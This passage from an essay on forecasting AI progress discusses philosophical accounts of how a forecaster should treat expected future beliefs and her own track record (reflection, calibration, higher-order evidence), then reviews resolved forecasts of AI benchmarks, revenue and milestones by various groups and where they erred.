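P_now(*A* | P_later(*A*) = *r*) = *r*.

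Reflection implies conservation of expected evidence but is stricter. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. Her mood swings with the news, so she expects her estimate next month to be either 70% or 30%, with equal probability. These average to 50%, as conservation requires. But if she thinks the swings are meaningless, learning that her estimate will be 70% would not move her from 50%, which violates reflection.

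Van Fraassen defended the principle with a bet. Suppose the same forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that next year's models will excite her into saying 70%, and she regards that excitement as worthless evidence. A bookmaker agrees to buy from her, for $50, a ticket that pays $100 if the milestone arrives by 2035. The sale goes through only if she reaches 70%, in which case he sells the ticket back to her for $70, making $20. He also offers a side bet in which he pays her $12 if she reaches 70% and she pays him $8 if she doesn't. The side bet is fair by her own probabilities, yet the bookmaker ends up $8 ahead whether or not she reaches 70%, and whether or not the milestone arrives. The side bet makes her loss certain, whereas Carlsmith's ticket seller lost money only if GPT-6 turned out to be scary smart.

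The Reflection principle gives bad advice in some cases. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects six kinds of counterexample. In one, from David Christensen, you are about to take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Under Reflection, you should already be 99% sure that you will be able to fly. In another, from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget the meal. You will remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten, so you will later assign a 10% probability to having eaten it tonight. This gives you no reason to doubt now that you are eating spaghetti.

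Van Fraassen (1995) observed that the critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens' song would derange him. He offered a new argument that did not rely on bets. Briggs instead limits the principle. You must obey reflection if you are certain that your later self will learn only true things and will respond to them exactly as your present conditional probabilities prescribe. Hardly anyone is certain of that, so Briggs adds a version for everyone else:

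P_now(*A* | P_later(*A*) = *r*) = *r* − *D*,

where *D* is the amount by which you expect *r* to overstate the support that your later evidence gives to *A*. If you expect *r* to understate it, *D* is negative.

One of the six examples, from Patrick Maher, shows how *D* works. You are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so persuasive that if he tells you it landed heads, you will be certain of it. He is right whenever he knows and half the time when he is guessing, so the probability that his report is true is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%. If you learn now that you will be certain of heads, you should therefore be 95% sure of heads, and *D* is the five points by which your later certainty overstates the evidence. With the flying drug, *D* is normally the whole gap between 99% and your present probability, so you should ignore the later opinion.

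The bookmaker can still take money from someone who follows Briggs's advice. Briggs replies that the bookmaker is profiting only from that person's suspicion that she will reason badly later, which Briggs calls self-doubt. This is different from contradicting herself, as she would if she gave a claim and its negation probabilities that added up to more than one. Briggs thinks self-doubt is entirely reasonable for anyone who has good reason to expect to reason badly.

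Expecting to make mistakes is not by itself a reason to depart from reflection. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock imagine a "Rational Joe" who knows that he sometimes misjudges evidence, but expects to overrate it as much as he underrates it. His expected distortion is zero, so he should treat his later probability as if it were sound. Likewise, a forecaster should subtract any bias she expects in her later probability before deferring to it, but she need not adjust for noise.

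It is hard to tell whether an expected change of mind would come from learning or from distorted judgement. Briggs imagines a university whose professors think it acceptable to choose what to believe. An agnostic applicant is 90% sure that studying there will make her believe in God. She should give that later belief some authority now if the university would teach her to notice evidence she currently misses, but none if it would only lower her standards. A forecaster about to join an AI company where everyone expects rapid progress faces the same question. She may expect her timeline to shorten because she will see unreleased systems or because she will spend time with optimists, but only the first is a reason to shorten it today.

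Carlsmith's nervous flyer should ignore his coming change of mind because he expects his judgement to be distorted. On AI, Carlsmith tends to trust his later self, mainly because he will have much more data by then. He also thinks some facts are hard to take in from a distance. A journalist may have the accurate casualty count, but Carlsmith trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means. He applies this in both directions, so if advanced AI is less frightening up close than he expected, he will count that as evidence that his earlier fear was excessive. He admits that this is a judgement call and that people also get used to things quickly. His argument about data applies to timelines better than his argument about seeing AI up close. By 2030 a forecaster will know how AI systems performed between now and then, but being awed by one of them will give her little evidence about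 when the next milestone will arrive.

### What a coherent forecaster must think of her own record

Her later self can't help her much if she thinks she is biased today, and the probability calculus makes that hard to think consistently. Suppose she gives a claim an 80% probability and knows that she does. She must then think there is exactly a 20% chance that the claim is false, so she can't consistently add that, given her tendency to overconfidence, the real chance is 40%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives a more general version, in which no coherent person with full knowledge of her own beliefs can be more than 99% sure of something and also think it more than 5% likely that her confidence is misplaced.

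The statistician Philip Dawid proved a stronger result in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making her next forecast must be certain that she will be perfectly calibrated in the long run. For example, if she gives 80% to infinitely many claims, she must be certain that the share that comes true will settle at 80%. The same holds for every other probability, and for any subset of her forecasts that someone chooses without using information she lacked when she made them.

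That certainty affects how she can respond to a bad record. Suppose that 60 of her first 100 claims at 80% come true. Because she gave each claim 80% after seeing all the earlier results, her own probabilities for the 100 outcomes are the same as for independent draws, and by them the chance that 60 or fewer would come true is about four in a million. An onlooker would conclude that she is overconfident, but she has to conclude that something very unlikely has happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, such a forecaster can't revise because of a finite record without becoming incoherent, however strongly the record suggests that she is miscalibrated.

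This is less absurd than it sounds. If Dawid's forecaster had taken seriously the possibility that she was overconfident, her early misses would have lowered her later forecasts. She could still be saying 80% on the hundredth claim only if she had given that possibility almost no weight at the start. She can learn from her record, but only in ways that her original probabilities already allowed for.

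The condition that she learns each outcome before the next forecast also matters, because forecasters of AI often publish many predictions at once. Suppose she gives 80% to each of ten claims that all depend on whether a single technique works, so either all ten will come true or none will. She is sure that the share that comes true won't be 80%, though its expected value is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 0% = 80%. She expects a large error, but the possible errors in each direction cancel out on average, so she has no reason to shift any of the ten forecasts.

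David Oakes objected in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that no forecasting method warrants the certainty that Dawid's theorem requires, because any fixed method is badly calibrated on some sequence of events. For example, it is badly calibrated in a world where an event happens whenever the method gives it less than 50% and doesn't happen otherwise. A forecaster who uses the method has to give that world a probability of zero. Nobody thinks our world is like this, but Oakes's result shows that a coherent forecaster's certainty about her calibration comes from the assumptions she started with and isn't evidence that she forecasts well.

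Together, the two results limit where an expected bias can come from. A forecaster can't find one in her own probability distribution, because that distribution implies that its average error is zero. Her expectation must come either from evidence she left out of the forecast or from doubt about her reasoning. If she left out evidence, she can add it and redo the forecast, as the writer at Redwood Research could. Doubt about her reasoning is harder to resolve, because she may have used all her evidence and still have reason to think she handled it badly.

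### Treating oneself as a thermometer

The encyclopedia illustrates this kind of doubt with a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach an airport fifty miles beyond the one in her plan. She then notices she is at 10,500 feet, where a lack of oxygen can impair a person's judgement without their noticing. The altimeter reading gives her a reason to doubt her calculation, though it has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. A colleague on the ground who did the same calculation from the same instrument readings could keep his conclusion. Similarly, a forecaster whose past dates have been too late has a reason to distrust her present date, but someone with a better record who reaches the same date from the same evidence needn't share that doubt.

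In 2009 the philosopher Roger White discussed how far people should treat their own judgement like a thermometer, trusting it only as much as they think it is reliable. Under the simplest rule, your confidence in a conclusion should equal the chance you would have given yourself of getting that kind of question right before you considered this one. Philosophers call the general approach calibrationism.

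Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% probability to claims that come true 60% of the time, and has enough resolved forecasts to be sure of this. She then studies a new AI milestone and concludes that it is 80% likely to be reached by 2030. If she treats her judgement like a reading from a thermometer with a known error, she should correct it to 60%.

We can check this with the Brier score used earlier, on which lower is better. She averages 0.56 if she keeps saying 80% and 0.48 if she says 60%. Someone who said 50% to everything would get 0.50, so taking her uncorrected forecasts at face value is worse than ignoring them, even though she picks the likelier side more often than not.

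The thermometer rule ignores how sure she was of each claim. Suppose she has 100 claims at 80%, of which 60 came true, and also 100 at 95%, of which 72 did. If she takes her overall success rate of 66% as her reliability, she should give 66% to every claim she favours. She then loses the information that her 95% claims came true more often than her 80% claims.

Sherrilyn Roush, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry and is a party to the dispute, has a rule that keeps this information. She starts from a calibration curve, which gives the objective probability that a claim is true for each level of a person's confidence in it. If you know that claims you hold with confidence *x* have an objective probability *y*, your new confidence in them should be *y*. Roush derives the rule from the widely held principle that your confidence in a claim should match what you take its objective chance to be.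 Our forecaster would lower her 80% forecasts to 60% and her 95% forecasts to 72%. If claims to which she gave 80% came true 90% of the time, she would have to become more confident.

Roush's account also avoids the problem that Dawid's forecaster faces. It treats the forecaster's probabilities and her reliability as separate functions, and coherence alone doesn't force them to agree. She can say without contradiction that her forecast is 80% and that her 80% forecasts come true 60% of the time, provided she isn't absolutely certain of both, and then move to 60%. *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush 2017) extends the rule to people who are unsure of their reliability, who should move less when their evidence of bias is weaker. If the forecaster thinks it 75% likely that her 80% forecasts come true 60% of the time, and 25% likely that they come true 80% of the time, she should say 0.75 × 60% +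 0.25 × 80%, or 65%.

Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz object that the simple thermometer rule ignores how well someone has reasoned. They imagine Anton and Ana, who have the same evidence. Anton correctly concludes that a claim is true, and Ana wrongly concludes that it is false. Both then learn that people in their condition get such questions right only 60% of the time. Under the thermometer rule, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion, and Ana is as rational as Anton. Under Sliwa and Horowitz's alternative, evidential calibration, both should be 60% confident that the claim is true, because that is the conclusion the evidence supports.

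Roush replies that Ana can't use this advice. Ana thinks the evidence points the other way, and the 60% figure doesn't show her that she is wrong about that. Miriam Schoenfield has argued that calibrationism faces a dilemma, which this example illustrates. If the rule starts from the conclusion a person reached, it excuses her for reaching it badly. If it starts from the conclusion she should have reached, she can follow it only if she has already avoided the mistake it was meant to prevent.

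Other philosophers think a person should keep a well-reasoned conclusion whatever she learns about herself. Brian Weatherson and Allen Coates argue that a rule of reasoning still applies when someone has evidence that she failed to follow it, so if the pilot did her sum correctly, she should go on believing the result. Ralph Wedgwood holds, on different grounds, that a conclusion is justified if the evidence supports it, whether or not the person has correct beliefs about that support. On these views, a forecaster whose evidence makes the milestone 80% likely should say 80%, even if most of her earlier 80% forecasts were poorly judged.

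A person who follows this advice can end up saying, "The milestone will probably arrive by 2030, but my evidence may well not support that." Horowitz argues that this leads to strange behaviour. The pilot would have to attribute her belief about the fuel to luck. She could even tell herself that if lack of oxygen had kept her from doubting her calculation, she was lucky to be short of oxygen. If she reasoned this way often enough, she could count each confident conclusion as a success and build up an excellent record without ever checking a fuel gauge. A forecaster who graded her unresolved forecasts by how sure she still felt about them would be doing the same thing.

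According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, it is an open question whether two incompatible standards apply in cases like the pilot's, one favouring belief and the other caution. In *Dispossessing Defeat*, González de Prado thinks that the pilot can be cautious without neglecting her reasons, because doubt about her own reasoning can deprive her of those reasons even if they are good.

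Forecasters can settle part of this dispute with data. Suppose our forecaster believes that some of her 80% forecasts rest on sound reasoning and others on hunches. She marks them in advance, 50 of each, and finds that 39 of the sound ones and 21 of the hunches came true, or 60 out of 100 overall. Saying 60% for all of them would give her an average Brier score of 0.48, while saying 78% for the sound ones and 42% for the hunches would lower it to about 0.42. Her record therefore supports leaving the sound forecasts almost unchanged. If she can't tell the two kinds apart in advance, neither she nor her readers can make use of the fact that some of her reasoning was sound, and the best she can do is say 60% for all of them.

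P2 can therefore be true, but a forecaster's suspicion that she is biased isn't enough to make it true. She needs evidence about how reliable her forecasts of this kind are, and that evidence has to be stronger than her evidence that she reasoned well this time. The best reason to prefer her judgement of bias to her forecast is that bias is usually easier to judge. Counting how many of her 80% forecasts came true takes less skill than predicting the course of a technology, and somebody else can check the count. Deciding which old forecasts resemble the new one is harder, and her judgement of bias may be no better than the forecast when it depends on that decision.

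### Whether a corrected forecast needs correcting again

A forecaster who accepts a correction may worry that each corrected forecast will need correcting again. Douglas Hofstadter joked in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a task always takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's Law into account. The equivalent for AI forecasting would be that progress is always faster than you expect, even when you allow for that.

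Suppose a forecaster's milestones have arrived on average three years earlier than the mean dates she gave. She has a new forecast of 2035 and corrects it to 2032. She should not subtract another three years, because she measured the three-year error on *uncorrected* forecasts, and 2032 is already corrected. Repeating the correction would take her to 2029, then 2026, and then 2023, which has already passed. If *f* is an uncorrected forecast, *T* is the date the milestone arrives, and the average of *T* − *f* is −3, then the average of *T* − (*f* − 3) is zero. One correction therefore removes all of her bias, assuming it is the same as before.

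The same mistake is easier to make with probabilities. Suppose our other forecaster, who has moved her 80% to 60%, looks up her record again and finds that the claims to which she originally gave 60% came true only half the time. She should still stay at 60%, because her reasoning about this claim originally led her to 80%, and such claims come true 60% of the time. Roush's rule likewise uses the confidence she reached from the evidence to pick the point on the curve.

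A forecaster should correct her forecasts a second time only if she has a record of errors in the corrected ones. Those errors might appear if her bias has changed since she measured it, or if she has started to adjust her first estimates because she knows she will shift them later. If milestones keep arriving a year before her corrected dates, she should move those dates another year earlier.

Even a long series of such corrections can have a limited total. Suppose each round leaves a third as much error as the last, so that she corrects by three years, then one year, then four months, and so on. The total approaches 3 / (1 − 1/3), or 4.5 years, so she will never move her forecast from 2035 to earlier than the middle of 2030. The corrections would add up without limit only if the remaining errors stayed about as large each time, and she would need a new set of resolved forecasts in each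 round to know that.

Hofstadter's law can't be literally true of a date that a person expects all things considered. It is better read as an observation that people who allow for delay tend to allow too little. Someone whose own plans have overrun even after she allowed for delay has a reason to allow more, and she can estimate how much more.

A forecaster who distrusts her judgement about AI could also distrust her judgement about her record, then distrust that distrust, and so on. Roush answers in the encyclopedia that nobody can doubt everything at once, and that a person has to leave some of her reasoning unquestioned in order to examine the rest. The forecaster can stop where she has no particular evidence of error. If she has reason to think that she remembers her successes better than her failures, she should recount both from what she wrote down at the time. Without a reason like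 that, a general sense that she might be wrong about her bias favours neither a larger correction nor a smaller one.

To measure her own bias, a forecaster has to know which of her forecasts she corrected. Lifland's median of 2050 already included a correction of unknown size, so its error would reflect both that correction and his original judgement. If a forecaster records both the date her reasoning gave her and the corrected date she published, she can later find out whether the correction helped.

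## Errors in forecasts of AI progress that have resolved

The best evidence for premise P1, that forecasters expect to err in a given direction, is their past errors on similar questions. Since 2016, several groups have published forecasts of AI progress that have since been checked. The groups underestimated progress more often than they overestimated it, and on some tests by a wide margin. But the errors vary widely between groups and subjects, and counting different forecasts can reverse the result.

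### Steinhardt's contest and the effect of a warning

In August 2021 Steinhardt offered prizes to professional forecasters on Hypermind for predicting the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The others were adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a system still recognises small pictures altered to fool it, and Something Something v2, which tests whether it recognises actions in short videos.

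For June 2022, the forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH, and the result was 50.3%. They predicted 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was 67.5%. They were close on the video test, with a forecast of 73.0% and a result of 75.3%, and they overestimated progress on the altered pictures, with a forecast of 70.4% and a result of 66.6%. On average, the results were about 12 points higher than the forecasts, or 3 points higher if MATH is excluded. The MATH and MMLU results were both far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought any score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely.

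The MATH result came from a single system, which its developers announced on the day the question closed. According to Steinhardt, the system raised the record from about 7% to about 50%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the same forecast would have been almost six points too high. The forecasters failed to foresee a very large jump, but the size and even the sign of their measured error depended on the exact day the question closed.

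Steinhardt considered whether he had hired poor forecasters. He had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026 with a tool that didn't limit the shape of their distribution. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. He didn't think specialists had known better. He had found Hypermind's MATH forecasts surprisingly aggressive when he first saw them, and he believed he expected faster progress than most machine-learning researchers did.

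Forecasters in the next round could learn from these misses. The 2023 results on MATH and MMLU both fell well within the distributions Steinhardt had published in July 2022, and the Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed again on MMLU. Their median in July 2022 was 72.5%, which Steinhardt publicly called too low because he calculated that combining two existing systems would already give about 74%. They had another month to revise their forecast. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, scored 86.4%, far outside their distribution. They did better on MATH, where the result fell within their range.

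*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The evidence for the researchers' improvement is thin, because it comes largely from Steinhardt, who forecast two questions and had practised calibration more than most of his colleagues. He also points out that experts who volunteer to forecast in public may be better at it than those who don't. Even so, the two groups responded very differently to the same warning, so a forecaster can't assume either that people who know about a past bias still have it or that they have corrected it.

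### A tournament that also covered climate technology

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a broader comparison because the same people forecast AI and other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists between June and October 2022, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They made forecasts, tried to persuade each other, and then forecast again. At least one participant cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate AI progress.

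By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results for AI. Superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred a probability of 9.3% on MATH, 7.2% on MMLU and 20.1% on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. Domain experts had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

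If the benchmark figures are the probability of a score at least as high as the real one, an unbiased forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many questions. By that standard, the experts were nearly right on QuALITY, and both groups' forecasts were clearly too low on the rest. But all four outcomes depended heavily on the same improvement in language models, so they may count as one or two surprises rather than four.

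The tournament's participants expected too much progress in two climate technologies, which is evidence against the explanation that cautious people expect too little of any new technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. A participant who reviewed all her technology forecasts could have found errors in both directions and concluded that she had no general bias, even though she had a large bias about language models.

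The two groups were about equally accurate across the whole tournament, although the experts did better on AI. Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

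Replacing one's judgement with a trend line, instead of correcting it, would probably not have helped with MATH in 2021. The researchers who built the test had observed that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and Planned Obsolescence quotes them as saying that substantial progress would need better algorithms. They were right that the existing trend would not be enough, but the progress came within eighteen months.

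### Forecasts made since late 2024

AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments to the public, ran a survey around the end of 2024 in which 421 people predicted how far AI would get in 2025. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the respondents as mostly junior AI professionals who expected advanced AI soon. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

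They predicted the best year-end scores on five benchmarks:

- RE-Bench, seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which 1 is the score of a human expert's solution;
- SWE-bench Verified, 500 software problems from real projects;
- Cybench, tasks from professional hacking competitions;
- OSWorld, simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document;
- FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics problems.

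The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was 20 points too low on Cybench, about 13 too low on OSWorld, and 7 too high on SWE-bench Verified. Counting from the scores available when most forecasters answered, the ratio of actual to expected gain was 0.6 for SWE-bench Verified and 1.7 for Cybench, with a median of 1.06 across the benchmarks. On MATH in 2022, the gain was more than seven times what Hypermind's forecasters had expected.

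The survey's respondents also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Some gave 80% intervals, and about 81% of these contained the result across the five benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue.

The respondents predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualized revenue (what they would earn in a year at their current rate) of $16 billion at the end of 2025. It was $30.4 billion. The survey's organisers had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from the previous August. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, which from the correct starting point gives about $22 billion. The old starting figure therefore accounts for about 40% of the error, and the rest arose because revenue grew by a factor of 4.8 instead of 3.4.

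Epoch AI also suggested possible reasons for the benchmark errors. Many respondents thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores on Cybench, since a system that does well on it might look dangerous. The 88% forecast for SWE-bench Verified was probably too ambitious for any single model, since all the models Epoch AI tested had solved only 87% of the problems between them.

During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best reported score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. The news made the forecasts more accurate, but forecasters overreacted slightly. The comparison isn't quite fair to them, because the 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, while the final result used Epoch AI's scores, which are usually lower.

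The respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from its models in cybersecurity, a 65% chance that it would do so for models acting autonomously, and a 30% chance for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings went up. If the three outcomes were independent, the forecasts would imply about a 12% chance of that, so the result is weak evidence that the forecasts were too low.

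The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the survey results came out, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

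The small number of problems makes the size of this error imprecise. A reader commenting on the post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the experts had forecast about two. The reader added that earlier models had each solved only one problem, but had solved three different ones between them. The experts' forecast was still clearly too low, because the question asks for the best score, which is at least GPT-5.2's 33%.

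Panellists also predicted METR's measure of the length of software tasks, in human working time, that an AI system completes with 80% success. In April and May 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The best system stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's model Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This exceeded the public's median forecast within three weeks. The expert and superforecaster medians allowed for less than half an hour of further increase with most of the year left, so they were very probably too low as well.

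Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, scored his own and others' predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In August 2025 he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, which he says was higher than most of the panel's predictions. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Months before Todd made his prediction, the AI Digest respondents had predicted a higher score than his for the end of 2025. On this benchmark at least, who made the forecast mattered more than how much information they had.

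Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast halfway between the old pace and the new one, in case the faster pace didn't last. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% as equivalent to an earlier rise from 2% to 4%, although steady exponential growth would have doubled 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards, though he is judging his own record.

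The largest error may be in a forecast about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 an OpenAI system appeared to solve one, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians have yet to formally validate the result, which could take years. If the result stands, the error is −28 years.

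AI 2027 made the opposite error on most of its numerical predictions. The scenario, published in April 2025, described AI progress month by month, and the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that real progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. AI 2027 predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be valued at $500 billion by June 2025, which OpenAI reached by October. But OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

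They got 65% by averaging within each category first, because seven of their 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average over all the predictions gives 75%. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Todd gives a later range of 70 to 90%. He also notes that the scenario described the course of events they thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecasts. Progress can therefore be slower than a forecaster's scenario without being slower than her median forecast.

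AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, which closed to entries that January (*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). It covers the whole year, so we can't yet compare the full set of forecasts with the outcomes.

### Where forecasters expected too much

*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021), the earliest analysis of Metaculus's AI questions, found more overestimates than underestimates among yes-or-no questions. It covered 41 questions about whether a development would occur by a given date, mostly within a few months. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. Dillon calculates that the chance of 11 or fewer would be about 2.5% if the questions were independent. Progress in AI tends to affect many questions at once, so the true chance is higher, and Dillon calls the evidence weak.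 Some questions resolved negatively when nobody had tried to improve the relevant score, or when a team had met the technical standard but hadn't sent its result to a journal as the question required.

Dillon learned little from the numerical questions in the same analysis about the direction of the crowd's errors, but a good deal about its confidence. Only two of 16 outcomes fell in the middle half of the crowd's distribution, where about eight would be expected. If the questions were independent and the distributions well calibrated, the chance of two or fewer would be about 0.2%. This supports reading "I expect to be surprised" as "I expect my forecasts to miss by a wide margin".

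Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned 111 Metaculus questions with prize money, 69 of which had resolved by June 2023. It found that the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers on AI topics, but that the errors showed no bias when combined.

Some of these overestimates were on questions that have little connection to AI capabilities. Open Philanthropy's analyst notes that one set of computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers posted in six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. A forecaster of AI capabilities should therefore give the benchmark errors more weight than they have in the pooled result.

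People have also overestimated how much AI tools would help them. In a randomised trial in 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source programmers complete 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on about half of them. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with the tools. Afterwards, they still believed the tools had cut their time by about 20%. METR's follow-up with newer tools pointed towards a speed-up, but METR doubted that estimate, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

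The programmers' error is especially relevant to P2 because it persisted even after they had done the tasks. It also makes self-reports poor evidence for grading forecasts. The AI Futures Project mentions a survey of Anthropic's technical staff in which the median estimate was that AI had doubled their coding output. The project's members have since lowered their own estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025.

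Most well-known public predictions about AI have given dates that were too early. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five of the 11 predictions it was tracking, four of them as misses. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had expected it to write 90% of code by 2025. Elon Musk had expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The site chooses the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most, and it grades them only as hits or misses, so an event that comes six months late counts the same as one that never comes. Todd thinks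 AI company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that events they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

Earlier optimists were wrong by decades. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's.

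The main measured errors, in order of when people made the forecasts, are these:

| Group | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, to 2021 | Number of 41 AI developments that would happen on time | About 17.5 | 11 | Overestimated |
| Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Underestimated |
| Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Underestimated |
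| Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | Adversarial CIFAR-10, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Overestimated |
| Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | Something Something v2, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Slightly underestimated |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened | Underestimated |
| Tournament domain experts, 2022 | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% chance | Happened | Underestimated |
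| AI Digest respondents | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| AI Digest respondents | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Overestimated |
| AI Digest respondents | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Underestimated |
| AI Digest respondents | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Underestimated |
| AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
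| AI Digest respondents | Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Underestimated |
| AI Digest respondents | Americans naming technology as the top national problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.625% | Overestimated |
| AI 2027's writers, 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Overestimated |
| Programmers in METR's trial, 2025 | Change in working time with AI | 24% less | 19% more | Overestimated |
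| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Underestimated |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Not settled |

### Which errors show up first

Counting the errors in such a table would be a poor way to estimate bias, because some kinds of error take longer to show up than others. The best score on a fixed benchmark can rise but not fall, so a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in spring but can't prove too high until the year is over. Anyone who scores a set of year-end forecasts in October will therefore find too many underestimates, even if the forecasters had no bias.

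Forecasts of dates have the same problem. Dillon found that six of the seven Metaculus date questions that had resolved did so earlier than the crowd's median. But many of the questions asked about distant milestones, and questions about milestones that are reached early resolve first. Lifland's two Olympiad medians, 2047 and then 2033, are another example. If the 2025 medal result meets the terms of his question, his errors were −22 and −8 years. We can measure these errors now only because the medal came early. If it were going to come in 2060 instead, his forecasts would still be open, and nobody would list them as overestimates of progress.

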